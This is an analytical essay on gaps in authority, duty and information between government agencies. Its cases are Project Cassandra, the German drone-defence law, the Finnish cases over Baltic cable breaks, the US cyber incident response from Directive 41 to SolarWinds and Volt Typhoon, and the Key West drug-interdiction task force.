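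These agencies had different uses for the same information. The DEA wanted arrests, and one of its people asked why it could not bring Hezbollah to justice if the group was breaking American law. Intelligence officers could lose a source through an arrest, and one complained that the DEA would "disrupt operations we'd been cultivating for years". Diplomats worried that action against Lebanon's banks would destabilise the country. After 2013 they were also negotiating over the nuclear programme of Iran, Hezbollah's patron.

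In December 2017 Politico published an investigation by Josh Meyer, which alleged that President Barack Obama's administration had derailed Project Cassandra to secure the nuclear deal. In this account, the Justice Department declined to bring charges because of tacit pressure from the White House, the government did not press the Czech Republic to extradite the arms dealer Ali Fayad, and officials gradually cut the project's staff and funding.

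Former officials rejected the charge, and Byman (2018) collects their replies in *Hezbollah, Drugs, and the Obama Administration*. Daniel Benjamin, the State Department's former counterterrorism chief, denied that the administration had ever sought to ease counterterrorism pressure on Iran and called the article a one-sided account from the DEA. Brian O'Toole, formerly of the Treasury, said that experienced career analysts had disagreed with the DEA's conclusions. Andrew Exum, a former Pentagon official, said that no administration had ever sided with the DEA over the CIA on a proposal the CIA felt strongly about. Exum was disputing the political motive, but he took for granted that the CIA had prevailed.

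The public record supports much of the DEA's description of the network but less of the charge about the nuclear deal. In 2011 federal prosecutors sued the Lebanese Canadian Bank over the used-car scheme, and the bank paid $102 million to settle in 2013. A US court had indicted Fayad. Snopes (2017) quotes Meyer's article, in which former officials note that the State Department condemned the Czech government's handling of his case. A speech in the Congressional Record (2017) alleges that the administration shut down Project Cassandra after concluding the deal. But in February 2016, about two weeks after the deal took effect, the DEA announced arrests in Europe and credited them to the project.

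Byman found that Meyer cited no specific source, apart from the suspicions of DEA staff, to confirm that the administration wanted to be soft on Iran. He thought it plausible that officials asked for more evidence with the deal in the background, and judged the article stronger on ordinary fighting between agencies. Levitt, a Hezbollah specialist at the Washington Institute, also objected to the article's partisan tone. His objection carries some weight because the institute is pro-Israel and Israel opposed the deal. But "unspoken pressure" would leave no documents, and the officials denying it had their own reputations to protect.

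### Unassembled evidence and conflicting aims

In early 1994, evidence about Aum was split between offices, with one holding the file on a missing lawyer and another the file on a bottle of acid. The agencies involved in Project Cassandra had already seen one another's evidence, so the files on that project should instead contain requests for permission, objections and refusals.

A clearinghouse like the one the Senate staff suggested might have helped with Aum, at least until November 1994. After that, the Japanese police needed someone who could order a raid and borrow protective suits. Sharing more information about Hezbollah would not have reconciled the DEA with the CIA, and it might have given other agencies more chances to object. The overlap on Hezbollah was rivalrous, with several agencies acting and getting in one another's way, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where each waits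 for another to act.

Only the White House stands above the Justice Department, the State Department and the CIA. If a president had openly put the nuclear talks first, the drug investigators would have been overruled but would have known why. No such order has become public, so the agents had to guess at the reason for each refusal, and some concluded that the White House was protecting Hezbollah.

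In January 2018 President Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, set up a team to prosecute Hezbollah's financiers and drug traffickers, starting with a review of the Project Cassandra cases. This made one team responsible for the criminal cases, but an attorney general cannot overrule the CIA or the State Department.

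## Drones and cut cables: attacks between crime and war in Europe

Unlike the American agencies that quarrelled over Hezbollah, European governments often do not know who they are dealing with. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, unidentified drones have flown over their airports and merchant ships have dragged anchors across cables on the seabed. The governments suspect Russia in some of these cases but have proved very little.

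The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence if it suffers an "armed attack", and NATO members have promised to defend any member that suffers one. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. A government that wants to hurt a neighbour without starting a war can therefore keep each act small. It can also work through a merchant crew or a drone pilot whom nobody can trace, so the neighbour cannot tell whether a government is involved.

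An incident below the threshold of an armed attack is treated as a crime or an accident until someone proves otherwise, so civilian authorities are responsible for it whether or not they have the equipment to respond. Counting several incidents together does not easily change this. In a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered a series of incidents as a whole and still did not find an armed attack.

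### Why German soldiers could not shoot at a drone

On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen airport stopped flights for about four hours after reports of large drones nearby. Police decided not to shoot because wreckage could have fallen on passengers, parked aircraft or fuel tanks. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the incident the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure so far. Drone reports also halted flights at Aalborg, in northern Denmark, two nights later, and at Munich on the nights of 2 and 3 October. The Munich closures disrupted the journeys of several thousand people.

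Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that pilots often escape detection and that experts suspect Russia of many of the flights over Germany. *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, in the left-wing daily junge Welt, objects that nobody has traced any of the reported drones to a foreign state. Both can be true, and part of the difficulty is that experts can suspect a state without anyone having traced a drone to it.

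The Federal Police protect air traffic at large German airports, and the police of the sixteen states are mostly responsible for dealing with drones elsewhere. The army had better equipment for finding and stopping drones, but the constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces to act for purposes other than defence only where it expressly says so. Its article on assistance between authorities lets soldiers lend equipment, watch the airspace and pass on the position of a drone or its pilot. The article also lets them help a state's police with a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident".

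The limits on that help come from a case about hijacked airliners. In 2005, with the attacks of September 2001 in mind, the German parliament allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft that somebody meant to use as a weapon against people on the ground. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2006. The court's summary, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives two grounds. The better-known one is that killing the passengers to save others would treat them as "mere objects" and violate their human dignity, even if they were likely to die minutes later anyway.

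The other ground matters more for drones. The judges reasoned that soldiers who assist in a disaster are helping the state police do police work, so they may not bring weapons of a completely different kind from those the police have. The judges saw no violation of the right to life in shooting down a pilotless aircraft, but they also struck down the part of the law that allowed it, because parliament had no power to authorise military weapons in this way.

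In 2012 the full court relaxed the ban on military weapons, but only for events of catastrophic proportions. Parliament did not amend the statute, so soldiers could still force an aircraft off course, make it land, threaten to shoot and fire warning shots, but not fire at a drone. Warning shots are of little use when the pilot may be several kilometres away. The army therefore had an authority gap, and police who lacked detectors and jammers had a capacity gap.

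### The German law of 2026

The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2025), was meant to close the first gap. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on 26 February 2026, and the upper house then approved it. Soldiers may now use weapons, jammers and similar means against drones to prevent an especially grave accident. When a state asks for help, the defence ministry now decides on its own. Previously, the defence minister had to consult the interior minister, which the government considered too slow. The Federal Police must also alert the army at once if there is evidence that a drone concerns national defence.

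Responsibility now depends on what the drone is doing and whose it is.

| Situation | Who acts | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| A drone disturbs an airport but shows no sign of attacking | Police, with army equipment if they ask for it | An ordinary danger to public safety |
| A drone seems about to attack people or critical infrastructure in one state | Army, at that state's request | A threat of catastrophic harm that nothing but force can stop |
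| The same threat extends beyond one state | Army, on a decision of the federal cabinet | The same |
| A foreign military drone enters German airspace | Army, as national defence | Grounds for believing that it is a foreign military drone |

The power in the last row is not new. The government argues that the army could always shoot down foreign military drones, like those that flew into Poland in September 2025. But when a small light appears over a runway, somebody has to work out within minutes which row applies, and the drone's owner has good reason to make that hard.

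A drone that hovers near a runway can close an airport without threatening a catastrophe, so the disruption in Munich would probably still be a police matter. However, the bill's reasoning lists attacks on airports that seriously affect supply routes among the cases for military force, so a defence ministry lawyer could argue otherwise. The army does not appear to have brought down a drone under the new power so far. The problem has grown, or at least people report it more often. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2026), the German Green party, cite 166 reports of flying objects at German airports in the first half of the year, 64% more than a year earlier.

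A second weakness is that the army keeps no forces on standby for this work, except around some large events such as summits. It is also allowed to help only if that does not endanger its main task of defending Germany and its allies. In a serious confrontation with Russia, when one would expect the most drones, the army might have no equipment to spare for the police.

The Greens voted against the bill. The Bundestag interior committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), records their complaint that the interior ministry could have taken over drone defence completely, but had pointed partly to the army and partly to the states, which left plenty of room to pass the blame if something happened. In the terms used for the other cases, they were predicting a duty gap. The governing Social Democrats replied that the ministry had just set up a drone defence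 centre and a Federal Police drone unit, so the prediction may turn out too gloomy. The committee also wanted the government to consider letting the operators of power stations and similar sites detect and stop drones themselves. It is currently unclear how far the operators' property rights reach into the air above these sites.

### The *Eagle S* and the Estlink 2 cable

On 25 December 2024 Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, failed. The Finnish authorities identified a nearby tanker, the *Eagle S*, and contacted it at 3:20 pm. It was carrying Russian oil under the flag of the Cook Islands, a small Pacific state. Such ships belong to a "shadow fleet", which *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) describes as up to 1,000 ageing vessels with obscure owners that export Russian goods despite sanctions.

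The crew answered that both anchors were up and secure, but an 11-tonne anchor was on the seabed. The ship went on dragging it for more than three hours and broke four more cables. The authorities then urged the crew to sail into Finland's territorial sea, the strip within twelve nautical miles of the coast where a state has most of its usual powers. Armed units of the Defence Forces and the Coast Guard boarded the tanker there without resistance, and the National Bureau of Investigation, a police agency, took over the case.

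This part went well. The military supplied helicopters and armed personnel, the police kept control of the investigation, and the authorities avoided a dispute over boarding a foreign vessel further out by bringing the ship into home waters. Estlink 2 was nevertheless out of service for about six months.

The case ran into trouble in court because the cables had broken outside Finland's territorial sea, in its exclusive economic zone, which can stretch up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the coastal state controls the fish, oil and gas in this zone, but foreign ships otherwise sail much as they do on the high seas, under the jurisdiction of their flag state. Article 113 of the convention requires every state to make it a crime for its own ships to break submarine cables, but a flag state may have little interest in protecting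 Finland's.

Article 97 is stricter still. After "a collision or any other incident of navigation", only the flag state or the accused's home country may prosecute the crew. The rule goes back to a 1926 collision between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and an international court allowed it. Shipping nations did not want sailors to risk foreign prosecution after every accident, so they reversed the court's rule by treaty.

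Prosecutors in Helsinki charged the tanker's captain and two officers. They argued that the men had known the anchor winch was in poor condition and had neglected their duties, but did not allege that they had meant to break the cables. The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case on 3 October 2025. Its *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) explains that this was an incident of navigation, because the anchor had fallen when its fastening failed and the alleged negligence concerned work on board. Finland therefore could not try anybody for the very serious economic losses it had suffered.

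Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law in Finland, called the result "completely unreasonable", since a ship whose flag state doesn't care could keep breaking cables. Finland faced an authority gap, and because the Cook Islands had the authority to prosecute but little reason to, there was also something close to a duty gap.

### The appeal, and a second ship

The prosecutors appealed, together with Fingrid and Elering, the Finnish and Estonian grid operators that own Estlink 2, and on 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. According to the digest in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, the judges reasoned in steps:

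- A crime takes place in Finland if its effects occur there, so Finnish criminal law applied.
- The Cook Islands had jurisdiction too, but their authority over their own ships did not exclude Finland's.
- Article 97 would have excluded it, but only for an incident, which means something like an accident.
- The anchor's fall could count as an accident. Three hours of dragging it after a false answer to the authorities could not.

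On this reasoning, much depends on the Finnish authorities' conversation with the ship. Had they not contacted it until all five cables were broken, the defence would have had a much stronger argument that the whole episode was one long accident. The ruling therefore gives coastal states a legal as well as a practical reason to call a suspicious ship early and record the answer, though it helps less when the authorities notice too late.

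The case went back to the district court, but the three officers had already left Finland. The ruling was open to appeal to the Supreme Court until 26 October 2026, subject to that court granting leave. The grid operators want about €105 million from the officers, who seem unlikely to be able to pay it.

By then Finland had another case, the *Fitburg*, a cargo ship it seized on 31 December 2025 on its way from St Petersburg to Israel under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The ship had dragged an anchor chain and part of an anchor for about 130 kilometres. *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (Perälä, 2026) reports that the chain crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaged two of the cables. This time the two defendants had to stay in Finland. On 5 November 2026 the district court sentenced the Russian captain to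 three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. It held that it had jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and their effects appeared in Finland. Both men had challenged this, and the captain will appeal, according to Reuters' *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026).

The finding of intent concerns what the two men knew about their anchor, and doesn't show that anyone in Moscow gave an order. Officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the cable breaks were accidents. However, Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) cites Western officials who say the Russian military tried in 2026 to test new technology for disabling undersea cables in the Atlantic. Russia may well be preparing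 to cut cables even if it did not cut these.

### The case against handing such incidents to the military

That uncertainty is the best reason for caution. If Finland had fired on the *Eagle S* as an attacker, and the officials who suspect bad maintenance are right, it would have used military force in response to an accident. Escalation is also a risk in the Baltic. When Estonia's navy tried to stop the tanker *Jaguar* in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace. Staying below the threshold benefits the victim too, because a prosecution gives the other government much less to retaliate against.

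In the German debate, critics objected mainly to soldiers doing police work. The Left party argued in the committee that the new power goes beyond what the Basic Law allows, and it expected police forces to buy less equipment of their own once they could borrow the army's. A police union representative said the power would send soldiers into situations that are plainly police matters instead of equipping the police.

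## Who handles a cyberattack in the United States

An intruder in a computer network can leave even less evidence than a drone over a runway. On 27 June 2017, computers froze at companies in dozens of countries, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The attack looked like ransomware, which criminals use to scramble a victim's files and then sell the key. But the attackers could not unscramble the files, and researchers soon concluded that the ransom note was a disguise. In February 2018, the US and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military.

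The delay matters because the attacker's identity decides whose case it is. The victim mostly wants its computers back, whoever broke in.

Officials may not know at first whether there is an attacker. In the autumn of 2026, the United States experienced a nationwide halt to flights, a global Outlook outage and disruptions to the National Security Agency's classified network. Officials insisted they had no indications of a coordinated cyberattack (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

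### One crime for every kind of intruder

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US law against hacking, applies to foreign military officers as well as private individuals. It makes it a crime to break into a computer and take information, to deliberately damage a computer by sending code, to demand money by threatening damage, or to traffic in stolen passwords. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. For most of these offences, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. The Act is narrower on people who misuse access they legitimately have. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not violated it by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database.

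The FBI can open a criminal case before anyone knows who the intruder is. The Secret Service can investigate many of the same crimes, but the FBI has primary authority in espionage cases.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not actions by victims. A company that traces its stolen files to a rented server, logs in and deletes them may be committing the same crime as the thief. It has to ask the server's owner for help or call the government.

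### Directive 41

In July 2016 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41. His adviser Lisa Monaco hoped it would answer a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" (quoted in MeriTalk).

*United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a White House directive, divides the response to a cyberattack into concurrent lines of effort.

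| Line of effort | Lead | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI, for the Justice Department | Collect evidence, identify the intruder, find other victims, disrupt the operation |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help the victim technically, fix weaknesses, warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combine intelligence, follow trends, find out what is missing |
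| The victim's own recovery | The affected agency, if the victim is a federal agency | Keep working, meet legal duties, deal with staff and the public |

The FBI leads the investigation because serious incidents "often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about who the attacker is, since the FBI also does intelligence work and can keep a case when suspicion shifts from a gang to a spy. The first agency to learn of an incident must quickly notify the other relevant agencies, a duty that nobody clearly had when the CIA learned about Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa.

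The lines of effort can still conflict. A technician who wipes and rebuilds a server gets the victim back to work but may destroy evidence, so the directive requires responders to balance the investigation against a quick recovery. Responders also generally leave it to the victim to tell other affected companies and the public, which protects the victim's reputation but can delay a warning.

The lead agencies formally take charge only of "significant" incidents, those likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. For these, officials can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, where the lead agencies meet with others. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, or two agencies can request one. Officials must set one up when an attack hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic.

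But Directive 41 changes no agency's legal powers, and each agency normally keeps control of its own people. The FBI, for example, coordinates the investigation but cannot give orders to the NSA. The directive can therefore close a duty gap but not an authority gap.

### What has changed since 2016

Directive 41 appears to still be in force. The organisations involved have changed more than the division of labour among them. Congress created CISA in 2018, and the new agency took over Homeland Security's role. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a White House cybersecurity coordinator chairs the group that sets policy during a major incident. President Trump's first administration abolished that post in 2018. Congress then created a national cyber director, whose office opened in 2021.

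CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a draft update of the national plan, still relied on Directive 41. In late 2025 the second Trump administration was planning to review the directive and a classified memorandum on how the government authorises cyber operations, according to PYMNTS. In March 2026 the White House published a new cyber strategy and an order on cybercrime. The order told a coalition of agencies to improve existing policy frameworks (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026). A memorandum that June set out responsibilities for classified, military and intelligence systems, according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026). No replacement for Directive 41 has become public.

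The leadership is less settled. Matishak reported on 20 November 2026 that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would act in his place. Three days later, the plan was instead for Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, to run the office in addition to his intelligence and AI duties while Davies sought Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). So for now, the official in charge of intelligence support also heads the office that coordinates cyber policy.

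### What NSA, Cyber Command and CISA may do

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive systems, and it may warn other agencies about what it finds in foreign communications and lend them experts. It is typically barred from operating in the United States and has no authority to track private civilian networks there, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*.

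Cyber Command, the part of the military that conducts cyber operations, has wide freedom abroad. A 2018 law recognised these operations as traditional military activity, which allowed the command to act outside its own networks. At a 2021 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Paul Nakasone, the general in charge of both Cyber Command and the NSA, said his teams had carried out eleven "hunt-forward" operations in nine countries to protect the 2020 election. Senator Tim Kaine could not recall ever receiving a War Powers notice about an offensive cyber operation, though Nakasone pointed to other strict notification rules (*To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, 2021).

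CISA, by contrast, can work anywhere in the country but has little power over companies. It can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous program, but can only advise a bank or hospital to do so. Since 2021 it has also had a narrow power to subpoena an internet provider for the name of a customer whose critical equipment has a known weakness. Some other agencies regulate particular industries. For example, after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report attacks.

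A 2024 presidential memorandum named CISA the national coordinator for protecting critical infrastructure. But its partnership with industry depends heavily on voluntary information sharing, as GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) explains. A 2015 law, also known as CISA, encourages companies to share information by protecting them from being sued for it. In November 2026, infrastructure associations urged Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

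### SolarWinds and the blind spot

In the spring of 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The update exposed about 18,000 organisations, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. They often worked through servers in the victim's own country, so a login controlled from Russia could look like an employee connecting from New Jersey.

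Nobody in the government discovered the operation. The security company FireEye found it while investigating a break-in to its own network, and made it public on 13 December 2020. The response then went much as Directive 41 prescribes:

- On 13 December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion. It could only urge private companies to do the same.
- On 16 December the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced a Unified Coordination Group.
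- On 5 January 2021 the group, which by then included the NSA, said the intruders were probably Russian.
- On 15 April the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Attribution took four months, and the agencies did not wait for it. The failure came before December, when they had no incident to coordinate.

Nakasone told senators on 25 March 2021 that foreign intruders had learned to rent servers in the United States, and that "there is a blind spot for us not being able to see them".

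The NSA may be able to follow a Russian operator's traffic abroad but must stop when the traffic enters the United States. The FBI can look inside a server there only with a warrant or a surveillance order, such as one under FISA. To get either, agents must first know which of millions of servers to ask about. The company that rents out the server has its logs and payment records but may have no reason to study them. The victim sees an ordinary American address. Nakasone told the senators that intruders could set up with an internet provider, do their work and take everything down "before a warrant can be issued".

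The NSA therefore lacks authority, the FBI lacks information, and the company renting out the server usually has no duty to fill either gap. Nakasone also complained that legal barriers and disincentives kept companies from telling the government about intrusions.

His explanation fits a quick operation better than it fits SolarWinds. The intruders had access for about nine months, which a few days' wait for a warrant cannot explain. The victims also included nine federal agencies, where the government was entitled to watch the traffic itself, but CISA's detection system, EINSTEIN, mainly recognised threats that were already known. A wiretap inside the United States might have helped somebody see the pattern earlier, but the government already had some of the evidence. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running Orion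 in late May 2020 and had told CISA. Neither the department nor the security companies it consulted understood what they had found.

Nakasone did not ask for the power to fill the gap himself. He told the committee that his responsibilities were "rightly outside of the country" and that the question was at the heart of the Fourth Amendment. Some senators favored the idea more than he did. SC Media's *Should NSA monitor your networks?* (2021) reports that he again turned down new legal authorities at hearings the following month. His restraint is understandable given the Church Committee's findings in the 1970s, since an agency looking for Russians on rented servers would also be looking at the servers' American customers.

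Other proposals did not involve the NSA. Some lawmakers wanted CISA to become the government's "quarterback" on cybersecurity, according to The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a 'blind spot' for detecting attacks* (2021), although the agency mainly gave advice. Nakasone mentioned rules that would require internet companies to identify their customers. President Trump had ordered such a rule for cloud companies in January 2021, and the Commerce Department proposed one three years later. Identity checks would make it harder for intruders to rent servers, though probably not for those with good forged papers or a willing front company.

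### Removing code by court order

The government may not delete an intruder's code simply because it has found it. Early in 2021 Chinese hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft Exchange, a program that many organisations use to run their own email. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March. Other groups rushed to break into servers whose owners had not yet installed them, and many intruders left behind a "web shell", a small script that lets them control a server remotely. Installing the fixes closed the original holes but did not remove the web shell.

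CISA and the FBI published instructions, and many owners cleaned up their servers, but at the end of March hundreds of servers in the United States still had web shells. Some owners probably didn't know about the web shells, and others lacked the skill to remove them. The agency with the best technical advice had no power to remove them for the owners.

The FBI went to a federal judge in Houston, who approved a warrant on 9 April. Agents connected to each web shell with the hackers' own password, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They did not install Microsoft's fix or look for other malicious code. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, and the FBI began notifying the owners, some of whom learned only then that anyone had broken in.

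One judge could approve all this because the federal rules of criminal procedure changed in December 2016. Normally a judge issues warrants for one district. The new rule lets a judge approve remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. Without it, the FBI might have needed a warrant in each district. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the change, objecting that a single warrant could let the government hack a vast number of computers. The two best-known removals deleted only code that the intruders had planted, but the computers' owners had no chance to object beforehand.

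The second removal concerned Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that hid its traffic by sending it through hacked routers in American homes and small offices. The routers gave it much the same cover as a rented server but left no rental records. Microsoft and US agencies described the group in May 2023. In December the FBI obtained court approval to remove the malicious code from hundreds of routers, most of them old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. After testing the commands on the same models, agents deleted the code and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that had controlled them.

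| Step | Exchange servers | Volt Typhoon's routers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft describes the campaign | 2 March 2021 | 24 May 2023 |
| A judge approves the removal | 9 April 2021 | December 2023 |
| The Justice Department announces it | 13 April 2021 | 31 January 2024 |
| Time from publicity to approval | 38 days | More than six months |

A faster court would have saved little time in either case, because most of the delay came before the judge's decision. The investigators had to identify the machines and find a command that would not break them, and in the Exchange case they also gave owners a chance to act first. The effects of removal are also short-lived. Restarting a router undid the FBI's block and left the device open to reinfection, and security researchers reported late in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its network.

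The hackers used the routers only to hide. In February 2024 American and allied agencies warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were positioning themselves inside critical infrastructure to prepare for a major crisis or conflict. A warrant to clean routers does not remove the same group from a water company's control systems if it has already entered them. The company has to find the intruder, with whatever help CISA can offer.

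### Fewer staff and an unfinished rule

CISA now has fewer people to offer that help. By June 2025 about 1,000 employees, nearly a third of the agency, had left (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). The Trump administration had dismissed some and encouraged others to go. In August 2026 Democratic members of Congress wrote to GAO asking it to investigate the effects and complaining that little is known about how the agency has replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

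CISA has begun to hire again. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to recruit about 300 people, and by September about 250 candidates were awaiting clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If they all start, they will replace about a quarter of those who left. But the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million. According to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026), that could mean 900 more layoffs, which would be more than a third of the remaining staff.

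Congress tried to address the information gap in 2022 by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once CISA's detailed rule takes effect, companies covered by the law will have to tell the agency about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it. In July 2026 it was aiming for September, after a funding lapse at its parent department had delayed meetings with industry (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still pending on 10 November, and in the meantime only civilian federal agencies had to report to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting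 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

The final text is still secret. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists the main disputes, including which companies the rule should cover and how it should fit with the reports they already owe other regulators. Those complaints are reasonable, since filling in several forms during an attack takes time a company needs to respond to it. Companies could send one report to one office, but then the government would have to pass it on to every agency that needs it.

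The rule would not have exposed the SolarWinds intrusion in the spring of 2020, because the victims had not yet noticed it. It would help more once several companies had each noticed something odd. CISA said in November that better reports would help it connect activity that otherwise looks like separate incidents. Some of the people who would do that work are still waiting for security clearances.

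## Lead agencies and joint centres: what happened when governments tried to close the gaps

Directive 41 named a lead agency to direct the others in each part of the response to a cyberattack. Governments can also repair a gap between mandates by merging agencies, sharing data, or putting staff from several agencies into a joint centre to work on one threat.

| Repair | Gap it can close | What usually remains |
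|---|---|---|
| Naming a lead agency | Duty | The lead agency gets no command over other agencies' staff and no new legal powers |
| Merging agencies | Duty, between the merged agencies | A boundary with every agency left outside, and one fewer backup |
| Sharing data | Information | Nobody has to read the data or act on it |
| Opening a joint centre | Information and duty, sometimes capacity | The home agencies can withdraw their staff and equipment |

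Only lawmakers or courts can close a true gap in legal authority, but a joint centre can sometimes work around one by bringing together agencies with different powers. The American system for catching drug boats works this way, and building it took about fifteen years of failures.

### Lead agencies that could not lead

A lead agency can call meetings, write the plan and ask other agencies for help, but if one refuses, the lead agency can only appeal to the White House.

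In 1987 the US government made the Customs Service the lead agency for drug smuggling across land borders and the Coast Guard the lead at sea, while the two agencies shared responsibility for smuggling by air. Attorney General Edwin Meese predicted "even more effective law enforcement". *Joint Interagency Task Force–South* (Munsing and Lamb, 2011), a study published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, concludes that the change did little to stop jealousies and duplicated work between agencies. Congress then had the military find smugglers' boats and the Coast Guard stop them, which left a gap between detection and interception.

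The Pentagon set up a task force in Key West, Florida, in 1989. It had no ships or aircraft of its own, so every day its staff asked the armed services what they could spare for the next 24 hours. The Coast Guard, the DEA and Customs kept control of whatever they lent and could withdraw from a mission at any time. DEA agents feared that leaks would endanger their informants, and the military staff classified intelligence that the police needed.

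In 1994 the White House drug policy office replaced it with a joint centre, now called Joint Interagency Task Force South. The new body had sole responsibility for detecting and tracking drug shipments in its area. It also received "tactical control" of borrowed ships and aircraft, meaning it could direct them during an operation while their owners kept command. The Pentagon halved its contribution, and Customs filled only eight of its 22 staff posts. For several years the task force stopped less cocaine than its predecessor had in 1992, though results later improved.

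### How a case passes through Key West

A typical case now runs as follows:

1. An informant tells a DEA agent about a shipment. Analysts in Key West compare the tip with radar, satellite images and intercepted messages.
2. The task force sends a Customs or Coast Guard aircraft to find the boat and follow it.
3. It directs a ship towards the boat. This may be a Coast Guard cutter, or an American or allied warship with a Coast Guard team aboard.
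4. Once there is reasonable suspicion of smuggling, the task force hands tactical control of the ship to a Coast Guard district. A warship lowers its own flag and flies the Coast Guard's, and the senior Coast Guard officer aboard takes over the law enforcement.
5. If the boat is foreign, the Coast Guard uses a standing agreement with the flag state to get permission to board.
6. If the team finds drugs, the Justice and State Departments settle with the flag state who will prosecute. Smugglers who cooperate provide the next tip.

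The hypothetical smugglers in the first section got close to the Florida shore because each handover between agencies depended on somebody taking the initiative. The agencies in Key West have agreed on the handovers in advance.

The Coast Guard still catches boats this way. On 11 September 2026 a patrol aircraft spotted a speedboat south of Costa Rica, and the cutter *Tampa* sent a helicopter and a small boat after it. The helicopter crew fired warning shots, and the boarding team detained three people and seized about 3.1 tonnes of cocaine. The *Tampa* stopped three more boats within the week, according to *U.S. Coast Guard Seizes Over 25,000 Pounds of Cocaine in Six Days* (2026), a government release.

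### Results, and the reasons for them

In 2009 the task force coordinated the disruption of about 220 tonnes of cocaine, more than 40% of the amount intercepted worldwide. The rest of the US government seized 40 tonnes. "Disruption" includes cargo that smugglers threw overboard, and the comparison slightly favours the task force because cocaine moves in much larger loads by sea than across land borders. The trend is more convincing. The task force stopped 59% of the shipments it was tracking in its main areas in 2000 and 87% in 2004. Between 2003 and 2009 the number of aircraft available to it each day fell from 20 to about eight and the number of ships from 12 to eight, yet seizures rose by more than 30%.

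Its own leaders accepted that most shipments get through, so none of this means that it was winning the war on drugs. But the tonnage is a fair measure of whether agencies can work together.

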